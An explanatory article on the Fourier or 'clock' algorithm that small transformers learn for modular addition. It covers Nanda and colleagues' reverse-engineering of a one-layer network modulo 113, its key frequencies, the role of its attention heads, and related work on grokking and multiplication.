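# The Fourier (clock) algorithm for modular addition in small transformers

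## The task, the network and the Fourier tools

The Fourier algorithm for modular addition, or clock algorithm, is a procedure that small neural networks learn when trained to add numbers that wrap round like the hours on a clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked it out from the weights of a one-layer transformer, a small version of the kind of network behind large language models. The network had learned the procedure only from examples of sums. Modular addition has since become a common test problem for studying how networks learn. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, call the problem canonical because it is simple to define but leads to complicated learning.

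The task is addition modulo a prime number P, called the modulus. The residues are the whole numbers from 0 to P − 1. The sum of two residues modulo P is their ordinary sum, minus P if that sum is P or more. For example, with P = 113, 70 + 50 = 120 and 120 − 113 = 7, so 70 + 50 = 7 (mod 113). There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 ordered pairs of residues, and a network that has mastered the task gives the right residue for every pair. Neel Nanda, the lead author, told the podcast AXRP (2023) that using a prime makes things a bit cleaner but is probably not necessary.

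The network converts each of the two numbers, a and b, into angles proportional to the number, which it stores as sines and cosines at a few frequencies. It then combines these into the sines and cosines of the angles for a + b. It scores every candidate answer c by how closely c's angle matches the angle for a + b at each frequency, and adds the scores across frequencies so that the right answer has clearly the highest total. Because a full turn brings an angle back to where it started, the network needs no separate step to wrap the sum around at 113.

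Researchers found the algorithm while investigating a puzzle about training. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on arithmetic modulo 97 and found that a network could fit its training examples perfectly, fail on unseen ones for a long time, and then suddenly get those right as well. They called this delayed jump grokking. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024), they discovered it by accident when a team member went on holiday and forgot to stop a training run. Their plots of the network's weights showed the numbers in a circle, but they did not identify the computation behind it. Tom Lieberum then reproduced grokking in a one-layer network and noticed that its internal values were strongly periodic. Nanda reverse-engineered the rest, which according to the account on AXRP took a week and a half of studying the weights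 and another week or two of refinement. Nanda put a first write-up online in August 2022, and the paper followed in January 2023. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced the name "clock" in *The Clock and the Pizza* and argued that some closely related networks add numbers in a different way.

### The main network, in order of computation

Nanda and colleagues trained many networks and analysed one, the main network, in most detail. It uses P = 113 and takes three symbols as input, "a b =", with its answer appearing at the position of the equals sign. Each number enters as a one-hot vector, a list of 113 entries that are all zero except for a single 1 in that number's place. This encoding carries no information about size or order. The vector for 7 is equally far from the vectors for 8 and 90, so the network must learn from examples alone that the residues form a cycle. Power and colleagues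 pointed out that, for a network that receives only such symbols, multiplying nonzero numbers modulo a prime p is the same task as adding modulo p − 1 with the labels changed.

The embedding matrix W_E converts each one-hot vector into 128 numbers. Multiplying a matrix by a one-hot vector selects one of the matrix's columns, so W_E works as a lookup table with one column per residue. This table can store any function of a, including a sine wave, because it only needs the function's values at 113 points. The network then adds a learned vector that marks the token's position in the input.

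From here on, each of the three positions has a running vector of 128 numbers, called the residual stream. Every later component takes its input from this stream and adds its output back into it. This description follows the general notation for transformers developed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

Attention comes next, and it is the only component that moves information between positions. The main network has four attention heads, each working with vectors of 32 numbers. At the equals sign, a head assigns a weight to each position in the input; the weights are positive and add up to one. It applies a fixed linear map to the vector at each position, multiplies the result by that position's weight and adds everything up. In the main network the equals sign gives itself a weight of only 0.1% to 0.4% on average, and removing that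 weight does not affect performance at all. In practice, then, each head splits its attention between the two numbers:

head output ≈ A · V(x_a) + (1 − A) · V(x_b)

Here x_a and x_b are the vectors at the two number positions, V is the head's linear map, and A is the weight on a. Because A depends on a and b, a head can multiply functions of the inputs as well as add them.

The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, comes next. Each of its 512 neurons takes a weighted sum of the 128 numbers in the residual stream at the equals sign, adds a constant, and applies the ReLU function, which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative values with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Without ReLU, the MLP could only add and rescale its inputs.

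The output matrix W_out maps the 512 activations back to the 128-number stream, and the unembedding matrix W_U turns the stream into 113 logits, one for each candidate answer c. The network's answer is the candidate with the highest logit. Since nothing nonlinear happens between W_out and W_U, they act as a single 113 × 512 matrix, W_L = W_U W_out, called the neuron-logit map.

The network is small even for this literature. Its attention and MLP layers have just under 200,000 parameters, about half as many as in the two-layer transformers of Power and colleagues.

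### From logits to loss

The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of these powers over all 113 candidates. The loss on a pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the right answer, and researchers average it over pairs.

A network that spreads its probability evenly gives each candidate 1/113, for a loss of ln 113 ≈ 4.73, which is chance level. The loss can be well above this when a network is confident and wrong, as networks that have only memorised their training pairs are on all other pairs. As Nanda explained on AXRP, a network would have to learn to spread its probability evenly across the candidates on unfamiliar inputs, and the training examples do not train it to do so.

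At the other end of the scale, the main network's loss on unseen pairs is 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. A simple case shows what this means. Suppose the right logit exceeds each of the 112 wrong logits by the same lead m. Then

loss = ln(1 + 112e^(−m)) ≈ 112e^(−m)

and a loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ corresponds to a lead of about 20. The network gives all the wrong answers together a probability of about one in four million. Real logits are less even than this, and pairs with a small lead dominate the average, so 20 is only a rough figure.

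The formula also helps compare very small losses. Each extra unit of lead divides the loss by 2.7, so the loss can double or triple while the logits barely change. Nanda and colleagues relied on this when they simplified the network. The residual stream has a skip connection around the MLP, so some information could reach the logits without passing through the neurons. Setting this connection to zero raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.12 × 10⁻⁷, and replacing it with its average raised the loss to 7.25 × 10⁻⁷. Accuracy stayed the same in both cases. The larger increase is nearly fourfold, but it corresponds to losing about 1.3 units from a lead of 20. Nanda and colleagues could therefore ignore the skip connection and treat the logits as W_L times the neuron activations.

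The same test gave a very different result for attention, where setting the output of the heads to zero raised the loss to 24.3. Removing the skip connection around the heads raised it to 19.1, even though that connection carries the same vector for every pair because the equals sign never changes. The vector seems to serve as a fixed offset that the neurons depend on.

### Training

Nanda and colleagues trained the main network on 30% of the 12,769 pairs (about 3,830) and tested it on the other 8,939. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) uses the same modulus and proportions. Training lasted 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training pairs. Each epoch processed all the training pairs at once and updated the weights once.

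The optimiser was AdamW, a standard method that adjusts each weight according to recent gradients and also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which is called weight decay. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, each update takes 0.1% off every weight, so a weight that did nothing to reduce the loss would halve in about 700 updates. After 40,000 updates, only weights that kept helping to reduce the loss would still be far from zero.

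The team also left out LayerNorm, which in most transformers rescales the residual stream before each component. They did this to make the network easier to understand, because without the rescaling most of its steps are plain matrix products. They also kept W_E and W_U as separate matrices, whereas some transformers use one matrix for both input and output.

Under these conditions the network reached 100% accuracy on its training pairs early on, but its accuracy on the test pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs. The pattern held across five random seeds, or starting points. The network's internals changed more gradually than the jump in accuracy suggests. Nanda and colleagues distinguish a period of memorisation, up to about epoch 1,400, from a long stretch up to epoch 9,400 in which the general algorithm forms while the test loss hardly changes. Between epochs 9,400 and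 14,000, weight decay removes what remains of the memorised solution, and the test loss drops. Their networks did not grok this task without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, which favours simpler solutions. With enough training data, training and test loss fell together.

### Fourier transforms on residues

The embedding is a function of one residue, the neurons and logits are functions of two, and each column of W_L is a function of the candidate answer c. The discrete Fourier transform rewrites any such function as a sum of waves. For a function f of one residue n, with P = 113, the sum is

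f(n) = constant + Σ [A_k cos(w_k n) + B_k sin(w_k n)], for k = 1 to 56

where w_k = 2πk/113 is the angle by which the wave advances when n rises by one. The frequency k counts the full turns that the wave makes as n runs once through the residues. At k = 1 each step is about 3.2 degrees; at k = 14 it is about 44.6 degrees.

Only 56 frequencies are needed because, on whole numbers, frequency 113 − k has the same cosine as frequency k, and the same sine with its sign reversed. He and colleagues use the same count in its general form, (P − 1)/2. With a sine and a cosine for each frequency, plus the constant, there are 2 × 56 + 1 = 113 coefficients for 113 values, so the transform loses no information. Any two different waves from the list are orthogonal, which means that their product, summed over all residues, is zero. A_k is therefore the sum of f(n) cos(w_k n) over all residues, divided by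 56.5.

A spike, meaning a function that equals 1 at n = 0 and 0 elsewhere, contains every frequency in equal measure. For P = 5, its constant is 0.2 and both of its cosine coefficients are 0.4. The terms add up to 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1 at n = 0 and to 0.2 + 0.124 − 0.324 = 0 at n = 1. For P = 113, the spike would contain all 56 frequencies. An arbitrary lookup table would usually spread its variation across many frequencies too. When a trained network's weights are concentrated on a handful of frequencies, as the main network's are on its key frequencies, that is unlikely to be a coincidence.

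*Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) describes a Fourier route as a natural way to solve modular addition. Combining the one-hot vectors for a and b by circular convolution yields the one-hot vector for a + b, and a Fourier transform turns that convolution into multiplication at each frequency. With all the frequencies, this method gives an exact spike at the right answer. Using only a few produces a peak with ripples around it, which is enough when the network only has to rank the right answer first.

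For a function of both a and b, such as a neuron's activation, the transform has a two-dimensional form. Its building blocks are products: the constant or one of the waves in a, times the constant or one of the waves in b. That makes 113 × 113 = 12,769 blocks for the 12,769 pairs. The blocks that matter most for modular addition are products of two waves with the same frequency. To see why, write α for the angle w_k a and β for the angle w_k b. Then

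cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

cos(α − β) = cos α cos β + sin α sin β

Since α + β is the same angle as w_k(a+b), the first two lines give the sum waves, cos(w_k(a+b)) and sin(w_k(a+b)), which encode a + b as an angle. One can recognise a cosine sum wave in a neuron from its coefficients on the cosine-cosine and sine-sine products. If they are equal and opposite, the two terms form a pure wave in the sum; if they are equal with the same sign, the wave is in the difference a − b. Most real cases are mixtures. For example, coefficients of 5 and −3 give 4cos(w_k(a+b)) + cos(w_k(a−b)).

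Researchers measure how good an approximation is by the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is one minus the ratio of the leftover variance to the total variance. An exact formula scores 100%, and one that is no better than the overall average scores 0%. In the mixture above, the two waves are orthogonal and their variances are proportional to their squared coefficients, 16 and 1, so the wave in the sum alone has an FVE of 16/17, or about 94%.

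Usage varies slightly between papers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), which studies an image-generating network that learns to add, defines FVE as the share of total power at each frequency. For the best-fitting wave at one frequency, with the constant set aside, this gives the same number. Zhong and colleagues rescale both the logits and the formula to mean zero and variance one before comparing them, so their figures depend on the formula's shape but not its overall size.

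FVE counts all variation in the logits equally, but the network's answer depends only on which logit is largest. A formula could reproduce 95% of the variance in the logits and still put a wrong candidate first for some pairs, if the missing 5% fell where the top logits were close. Nanda and colleagues therefore also ran ablations, in which they removed part of the computation or replaced it with the proposed formula and measured the loss again.

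## Numbers as rotations: the embedding and its key frequencies

The algorithm starts in the embedding matrix W_E. For each frequency k that the network uses, it stores a residue a as the point (cos w_k a, sin w_k a), which lies on the unit circle at angle w_k a. Adding 1 to a rotates this point by w_k.

Adding b to a moves the point b more steps, so the angle for a + b is the angle for a plus the angle for b. If the ordinary sum reaches 113, subtracting 113 takes k whole turns off the angle, which leaves the point in the same place.

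### A worked example

If we measure angles in steps of 1/113 of a turn, residue a has position ka mod 113 at frequency k. For example, let k = 14 and consider 70 + 50, which is 7 (mod 113). The position of 70 is 76, because 14 × 70 = 980 = 8 × 113 + 76, and the position of 50 is 22, because 14 × 50 = 700 = 6 × 113 + 22. These positions add up to 98, which is the position of 7, because 14 × 7 = 98.

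At k = 35 the sum runs past a full turn. The positions are 77 and 55, which add up to 132, and 132 − 113 = 19. The position of 7 is 35 × 7 = 245, which also leaves 19 after two full turns. The same check works at all five frequencies on which the main network relies:

| k | Position of 70 | Position of 50 | Sum mod 113 | Position of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 76 | 22 | 98 | 98 |
| 35 | 77 | 55 | 19 | 19 |
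| 41 | 45 | 16 | 61 | 61 |
| 42 | 2 | 66 | 68 | 68 |
| 52 | 24 | 1 | 25 | 25 |

The network holds the sine and cosine of each position, however, not the position itself. At k = 14, 70 is the point (−0.47, −0.88), 50 is (0.34, 0.94) and 7 is (0.67, −0.74). Adding the first two points coordinate by coordinate gives (−0.13, 0.06), which is close to the centre of the circle and far from the point for 7. The addition formula gives the right cosine, (−0.47)(0.34) − (−0.88)(0.94) = 0.67, but it requires multiplying coordinates of a by coordinates of b. W_E handles each number separately, so it cannot form these products. The attention and MLP layers have to combine the coordinates it supplies.

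### Why a prime modulus makes all frequencies equivalent

At k = 1 the residues go round the circle in their usual order. At any other nonzero frequency they occupy the same 113 positions in a different order. No two residues share a position. If a and a′ had the same position at frequency k, then 113 would divide k(a − a′). Since 113 is prime, it would divide k or a − a′. It cannot divide k, which lies between 1 and 112, so it would divide a − a′, which means a and a′ are the same residue.

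At k = 14, the residue one step round from 0 is 105, because 14 × 105 = 1,470 = 13 × 113 + 1. The residues therefore go round in the order 0, 105, 97, 89 and so on, dropping by 8 each time. At k = 35 the step is 42, so the order is 0, 42, 84, 13 and so on. Different frequencies therefore place different numbers close together. For example, 0 and 8 are neighbours at k = 14 but almost opposite each other at k = 35.

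*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule to compare neurons that learned different frequencies. Relabelling the residues by their place in the new order turns a wave of any such frequency into a wave of frequency 1. After relabelling, neurons from three kinds of network trained with modulus 59 showed the same single wave.

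With a composite modulus, some frequencies lose information. McCracken and colleagues give the example of frequency 11 with modulus 66. Since 11 divides 66, the wave takes only six different positions, and eleven residues share each one. A network using this frequency alone could find only the remainder of a sum after division by 6. With modulus 67, which is prime, the same frequency gives every residue its own position. Networks can still learn composite moduli because other frequencies can supply the missing information, and McCracken and colleagues found that whether the modulus was prime or composite had little effect on what their networks learned.

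For P = 113, nothing in the task favours frequency 14 over frequency 15. Nanda's first write-up of the work, Nanda and Lieberum (2022), *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, describes 56 analogous solutions, one for each frequency, and notes that the frequencies a network settles on vary with the random seed. Nanda and colleagues also analysed a simplified model of training in which every frequency starts in a neuron at the same small size but with random phases. In this model, the starting phases determine which frequency ends up largest in that neuron. Nanda and Lieberum also report an observation by Eric Michaud which suggests that the starting weights influence the embedding too. Michaud projected an untrained embedding onto the main directions of the same network's trained embedding, and the points already formed a rough circle.

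### The spectrum of W_E

Each of the 128 rows of W_E is a function of a, so it has a Fourier transform. Collecting the coefficients from all 128 rows gives the embedding of a in the form

W_E[a] = constant + Σ [cos(w_k a) p_k + sin(w_k a) q_k], for k = 1 to 56

where p_k and q_k are vectors of 128 numbers. If these two vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the 113 embeddings trace a circle in the plane that contains them; otherwise they trace an ellipse. The 128 dimensions have room for many such planes, and a later layer can recover cos(w_k a) or sin(w_k a) with a suitable weighted sum. The combined length of p_k and q_k measures how much of frequency k the embedding contains.

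Nanda and colleagues computed these lengths for the main network and found only six frequencies of notable size: 14, 31, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The other fifty were negligible.

In the introductory talk *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda (2024) pointed out that a Fourier transform is a rotation, so there is no reason to expect it to make a random matrix look sparse. If the entries of W_E were drawn independently from a bell curve, each wave's vector of 128 coefficients would have nearly the same length, typically within about 6% of the average.

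Because weight decay removes weights that do not help, Nanda and Lieberum treat a frequency's size in W_E as a sign of how much the network depends on it. This works for five of the six frequencies. The sixth, frequency 31, is large in the embedding but hardly appears in the neurons, and they did not know why. It may have lowered the training loss slightly, or the network may have used it earlier in training.

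### From the embedding to the key frequencies

The key frequencies, those that matter for the answer, are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Frequency 31 shows why Nanda and colleagues did not simply take the largest peaks in W_E. For their other networks, they instead took the Fourier transform of the columns of the neuron-logit map W_L over the candidate answers c and kept the frequencies with non-negligible coefficients.

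W_L is a better place to look because later layers can filter out a wave in the embedding, whereas W_L is the last step before the logits. A frequency absent from W_L also cannot affect how a neuron's contribution varies across candidates. In the main network, the five key frequencies account for almost all of W_L.

The method also works when the embedding is not sparse at all, as in the networks that Nanda and colleagues trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Even a network that generalises does not need sparsity in W_E. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) froze a random embedding in one-layer transformers, so that training could change only the later layers. The networks still grokked modular addition. With 128 random numbers per residue, the residues'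 embeddings are linearly independent, so a weighted sum of those numbers can reproduce any function of a, including the waves. The later layers could learn those sums.

Sparsity in W_E can therefore reveal a Fourier method, but its absence does not rule one out. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks without attention on addition modulo 31, then checked both the frequencies in the input weights and how well a trigonometric formula fits the logits. All the training methods that led to grokking produced the same Fourier-based computation, even though the effective number of neurons in the first hidden layer ranged from about 154 to 254 out of 256.

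### How much a sparse spectrum proves

Nanda and colleagues call the periodic patterns in the network suggestive evidence and base their case on further tests. The patterns seem to matter for learning. In *Sparse Fourier Regularization for Modular Arithmetic Models*, Dalal, Rathod and Rangamani added a training penalty that pushes most Fourier coefficients of the embedding and unembedding towards zero. Their networks learned modular arithmetic up to three times faster, which would be hard to explain if the sparse spectrum were only a by-product of some other method.

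The same circular embedding can serve different operations. Furuta and colleagues found that networks trained on subtraction learn sparse embeddings similar to those for addition. They froze the embedding from a network that had grokked one of these operations and trained new later layers on the other, which made training faster in both directions. When they instead froze the later layers from an addition network and trained a new embedding and unembedding, the network could not learn subtraction. Addition and subtraction therefore differ mostly in what happens after the embedding.

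Measurements of W_E alone also cannot settle the dispute over whether networks add by the clock or the pizza method. As McCracken and colleagues describe, both accounts start from the same circular embedding. They differ only after attention, where the network adds the two angles in the clock account and averages the two points in the pizza account.

### Multiplication and the choice of basis

Whether a spectrum looks sparse also depends on the order in which the transform takes the residues. The usual order 0, 1, 2, … is natural for addition, since adding 1 moves every residue one place along, but it does not suit multiplication. Furuta and colleagues trained transformers on multiplication modulo 97 and found that the embedding used all frequencies about equally, which made the method look different from the one for addition and less orderly.

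Nguyen (2026) argued in *The Discrete-Log Clock* that the dense spectrum came from the choice of order. Nguyen trained a transformer with the main network's dimensions and training settings to multiply the residues 1 to 112 modulo 113. The powers of 3 modulo 113 begin 1, 3, 9, 27, 81, 17, 51, 40, 7 and reach all 112 of these residues before repeating. The exponent that produces a residue is its discrete logarithm, so the discrete logarithm of 7 is 8.

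Multiplying two powers of 3 adds their exponents, and the exponents wrap round at 112. For example, 70 × 50 = 3,500, which is 110 modulo 113. The discrete logarithms of 70 and 50 are 103 and 66. They add up to 169, which wraps to 57, the discrete logarithm of 110. Relabelling numbers by their discrete logarithms therefore turns multiplication into addition, as Power and colleagues had pointed out, so a network should be able to learn the same method for both operations.

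This change of basis only reorders the rows of the embedding table. Nguyen put the row for 1 first, followed by the rows for 3, 9, 27 and so on, and then applied an ordinary Fourier transform to the 112 rows. In this basis, the waves are cos(2πk·log₃(a)/112) and the matching sines.

Nguyen measured sparsity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all frequencies have the same size and close to 1 when a single frequency dominates. It rose from 0.071 in the usual order to 0.579 in the new one. Four frequencies (2, 8, 47 and 56) were more than five times the median size in the new order, while none were in the usual order. The neurons also became sparser. In the new order, 496 of the 512 each had more than 85% of their Fourier energy at a single frequency, up from none.

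The coefficient is sensitive to small values outside the peaks, so it can be as low as 0.579 even for a pattern this clear. If four of the 56 frequencies were equally large and the rest were zero, the coefficient would be 0.93. If each of the other 52 were instead 4% as large as a peak, it would fall to about 0.59, even though the four peaks would still hold about 98% of the energy.

Number theory predicts the dense spectrum that Furuta and colleagues observed in the usual order. When the modulus is prime, a classical result on Gauss sums implies that a sine and cosine pair at one frequency in discrete-log order spreads equally over all the nonzero frequencies in the usual order. A network that used only a handful of frequencies in discrete-log order would therefore appear to use all of them in the usual order.

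One of their own experiments also supports Nguyen's reading. They froze the layers between the embedding and unembedding of an addition network, then trained a new embedding and unembedding for multiplication. With little training data, this made the network learn faster, and the reverse swap helped addition too. This is expected if both operations combine angles the same way and differ mainly in how they assign angles to numbers. Freezing the embedding from addition instead stopped the network from learning multiplication, because that embedding had kept only a few frequencies for numbers in their usual order, and a wave in discrete-log order needs all of them.

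The multiplication table fixes the order almost completely. Some other residues could replace 3 as the starting point, but this would only renumber the frequencies. Nguyen therefore had little room to search through many orders for one with a sparse spectrum, which would have made the sparsity weak evidence.

Because 112 is not prime, the frequencies in the new basis are not all equivalent. Of the four, only frequency 47 gives each residue its own position. Frequency 2 puts two residues at each position, frequency 8 puts eight at each, and frequency 56 only separates even logarithms from odd ones. The network has to combine frequencies to identify the right product by a clear margin.

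Nguyen found similar sparse spectra for ten primes from 59 to 113. At P = 113, however, they appeared in only about 80% of random seeds, and Nguyen does not explain what the other networks learned. The study includes no ablations of the four frequencies. The evidence is strong that the embedding has a Fourier structure, but weaker that the network multiplies by following exactly the steps of the clock algorithm.

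For composite moduli, one order is not enough, because some nonzero residues have no multiplicative inverse and no single list of powers covers them all. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (Chen, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) studied multiplication modulo 165 (3 × 5 × 11). It grouped the residues into eight classes by their greatest common divisor with 165 and reordered each class according to its own multiplication table. A subset of the available frequencies then accounted for over 94% of the energy in each of the five classes large enough to analyse. This is weaker evidence than a few peaks among 56 frequencies, because the smallest of those five classes has only eight members and therefore very few frequencies.

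## How attention heads multiply sines and cosines

The embedding supplies the cosine and sine of the angle for a, and separately those for b. To encode the answer, the network has to turn these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle. By the angle-addition identities, this takes products of a wave in a with a wave in b. With w short for the w_k of one key frequency, cos(w(a+b)) needs cos(wa) cos(wb) and sin(wa) sin(wb), while sin(w(a+b)) needs sin(wa) cos(wb) and cos(wa) sin(wb). The main network has five key frequencies, so it needs twenty products. McCracken and colleagues describe the same step in terms of complex numbers. If cos(wa) + i sin(wa) stands for the point for a, adding two angles means multiplying two complex numbers.

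A linear layer cannot form these products. It only takes weighted sums of its inputs, so it can only combine waves in a and waves in b into functions of the form f(a) + g(b). In the two-dimensional Fourier transform, these functions contain only terms that are constant in a or in b, while cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) contain only terms that vary with both. The two sets of terms are orthogonal, so the best approximation of cos(w(a+b)) by any f(a) + g(b) is zero everywhere, which explains 0% of the variance.

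The products must therefore come from a non-linear step. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* lists three in a one-layer transformer: the softmax that sets the attention weights, the multiplication of those weights by the vectors a head copies, and ReLU. According to the write-up, the main network forms its products with both attention and ReLU. Nanda considered attention the obvious way to multiply, found the use of ReLU very surprising, and called the details "highly convoluted". Nanda and colleagues attribute the non-linear step to the attention and MLP layers together, although McCracken and colleagues later summarised the account as attributing it to attention.

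### The attention weights as waves

At the equals sign, each head multiplies the residual stream vector by one matrix to get a query. It multiplies the vector at each position by another matrix to get that position's key. A position's score is the dot product of its key with the query, and softmax turns the scores into weights.

The third symbol is always the equals sign, so the query is the same for all 12,769 pairs. The score at the first position therefore depends only on a. Each head in effect has a lookup table C with one entry per residue, and the score is C[a] plus a constant for the position. The score for b uses the same table, because both numbers go through the same embedding and key matrices.

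The equals sign gives itself almost no weight, so the softmax effectively compares two scores. Leaving out the position constants, the weight on a is

A = e^(C[a]) / (e^(C[a]) + e^(C[b])) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(C[a] − C[b])))

This is the sigmoid function of C[a] − C[b]. It equals 0.5 when the two scores are equal and approaches 1 or 0 as the difference between them grows. If the position constants differed much, a head would give more weight to one position on average. Balcells (2024), in *Grokking Modular Addition*, repeated much of the analysis on a saved copy of the main network and found that all four heads weight the two numbers equally on average, so the constants must nearly cancel.

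In the main network, each head's table is close to a single wave. Nanda and colleagues fitted one cosine and sine pair to each table, and the fits explained 99.0%, 95.2%, 99.1% and 92.4% of the variance in heads 0 to 3.

The sigmoid is also close to a straight line in practice, with a linear fit explaining 97.5% of the variance. Nanda and colleagues found this striking because C[a] − C[b] runs from about −5 to 5, and the sigmoid is almost flat at both ends of that range. The line fits well partly because most pairs fall between those ends, since a large difference requires one number near the top of the wave and the other near the bottom.

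Putting a single wave into a straight line gives a simple formula for the weight on a:

A ≈ 0.5 + g(cos(wa) − cos(wb)) + h(sin(wa) − sin(wb))

The constants g and h differ from head to head. Nanda and colleagues fitted this formula directly to the attention weights:

| Head | FVE of the formula | Frequency k | g (cosines) | h (sines) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0% | 35 | −0.26 | −0.14 |
| 1 | 98.5% | 42 | 0.27 | −0.04 |
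| 2 | 99.1% | 52 | 0.29 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 97.9% | 42 | −0.26 | 0.04 |

In head 2, for example, the inputs to 70 + 50 are the points (0.23, 0.97) and (1.00, 0.06) at k = 52. Subtracting 50's coordinates from 70's gives −0.76 for the cosines and 0.92 for the sines, so the weight on 70 is 0.5 + 0.29(−0.76) − 0.05(0.92), or about 0.23. The remaining 0.77 goes to 50. If the inputs come in the other order, the differences change sign and the formula gives 0.77 for the first number, which is now 50, so each number keeps the same weight in either order.

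The formula fails at the extremes. For heads 0 and 2, it gives values from about −0.09 to 1.09, but attention weights always lie between 0 and 1.

### Multiplying the weight by what the head copies

If V(a) and V(b) are the vectors that a head copies from the two number positions, its output, A · V(a) + (1 − A) · V(b), splits into two parts:

head output = ½[V(a) + V(b)] + (A − ½)[V(a) − V(b)]

The first part is a plain average, which contains no products of a with b. The second part multiplies a difference between waves in the attention weight by a difference between copied vectors. If V(a) contains waves of the same frequency as the attention weight, the second part contains the products the identities require.

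Suppose first that h is zero, so that A − ½ = g(cos(wa) − cos(wb)), and that V copies the cosine and the sine into separate coordinates. Leaving out the factor g, the second part of the output is then

cosine coordinate: (cos(wa) − cos(wb))² = 1 + ½cos(2wa) + ½cos(2wb) − cos(w(a+b)) − cos(w(a−b))

sine coordinate: (cos(wa) − cos(wb))(sin(wa) − sin(wb)) = ½sin(2wa) + ½sin(2wb) − sin(w(a+b))

Both sum waves appear, one in each coordinate. Their minus signs do not matter, since the next layer can reverse them with negative weights. A nonzero h shifts the phase of the sum waves, which rotates the point for a + b by a fixed angle. The next layer can undo this rotation too.

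In the example above, the squared difference of the cosines is 0.58. The terms on the right of the first line add up to the same value: 1 − 0.45 + 0.50 − 0.18 − 0.29 = 0.58. The 0.18 is the cosine for 7, the correct answer, at k = 52. Squaring also produces the other four terms.

Some of these extra terms are waves in 2a and 2b. Doubling the angle doubles the frequency, so a head at k = 35 produces waves of frequency 70, which on whole numbers are the same as waves of frequency 43. A head at k = 52 produces waves of frequency 104, which is equivalent to 9. Neither 43 nor 9 is a key frequency. The size of the wave in a − b depends on the coordinate. When h is zero, this wave is as large as the sum wave in the cosine coordinate and absent from the sine coordinate.

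No weighted sum of the head's coordinates can keep the sum wave and remove the doubled waves. In any such sum, each doubled wave has half the amplitude of the sum wave, and the two together have half its variance. But the doubled waves are much weaker in the neurons' activations. Balcells found five groups of neurons, one for each key frequency, in which waves and same-frequency products at that frequency account for 93% to 100% of the variance. Those terms don't include the doubled waves, which can therefore make up at most 7%. Either attention's product is a small part of these neurons' input, or ReLU adds doubled waves that offset those from attention.

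The expansion also shows that the product depends on how far apart the two numbers are. The sine coordinate, for instance, simplifies to

−(1 − cos(w(a−b))) · sin(w(a+b))

and the same factor, 1 − cos(w(a−b)), multiplies the whole cosine coordinate as well. It reaches 2 when the two points are opposite each other on the circle and falls to zero when a = b. The reason is simple: when the two numbers are equal, the head is mixing two copies of the same vector, so changing the weights makes no difference. (This ignores the small effect of the vectors that mark position.) The plain average behaves in the opposite way, being longest when the two points coincide and shrinking almost to nothing when they are opposite.

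### The roles of the four heads

Whether a head multiplies usefully depends on both its attention weights and the waves it copies. Nanda and colleagues took the Fourier transform of what each head copies, using its combined output and value matrix, which Elhage and colleagues call the OV circuit. Heads 0 and 2 copy almost nothing but the frequency that controls their attention (35 for head 0 and 52 for head 2), so they produce the products needed for cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) at those frequencies.

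Heads 1 and 3 both have attention weights that vary at frequency 42, but they copy all five key frequencies. Either head on its own would multiply a wave of frequency 42 by waves of the other four, giving mixed products such as cos(w₄₂a) cos(w₁₄b), which do not appear in the angle-addition identities.

The two heads avoid this by cancelling each other's variation. Their coefficients in the table are almost exact opposites: 0.27 and −0.26 for the cosines, and −0.04 and 0.04 for the sines. When head 1 puts more weight on a, head 3 puts about the same amount more on b, so their weights on a always add up to roughly 1. If both heads copy the same vector V, their combined output is

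(A₁ + A₃)V(a) + (2 − A₁ − A₃)V(b) ≈ V(a) + V(b)

where A₁ and A₃ are the weights on a in heads 1 and 3. The products have gone, and what remains is the sum of the separate waves for a and b. The small mismatch between 0.27 and 0.26 would leave a product about 4% as large as head 1's own, although coefficients rounded to two decimal places cannot settle its exact size.

This cancellation depends on the two heads copying nearly the same vectors. Nanda and colleagues report that the heads' OV circuits are almost exactly the same, and support this by comparing how much of each frequency the heads copy. Equal amounts don't quite establish that the vectors match, since two vectors can have the same length but point in different directions. If the heads copied opposite vectors, their averages would cancel and their products would add up. The neurons provide some indirect evidence against this. A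 neuron receiving input from such heads would respond to mixed products of different frequencies, but 433 of the 512 neurons have over 85% of their variance at a single frequency.

Nanda and colleagues describe heads 1 and 3 as amplifying the embedding. They speculate that weight decay keeps W_E small and that the network compensates by using these two heads to enlarge the waves. The transformer's structure suggests that the two heads also carry waves to the neurons. Only attention moves information between positions, so every wave that reaches the neurons must pass through a head. Since heads 0 and 2 copy little besides frequencies 35 and 52, the waves at 14, 41 and 42 must arrive almost entirely through heads 1 and 3.

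### Testing the attention account

To test the straight-line approximation, Nanda and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with its best linear fit and ran the network again. The test loss fell from 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.12 × 10⁻⁷. By the rough conversion between loss and lead, this is a slight improvement, adding about 0.13 to a lead of around 20. The result shows that the network does not rely on the sigmoid's curve. The loss may have fallen because the curve creates extra waves, such as waves in 3a and 2a − b, that a straight line does not.

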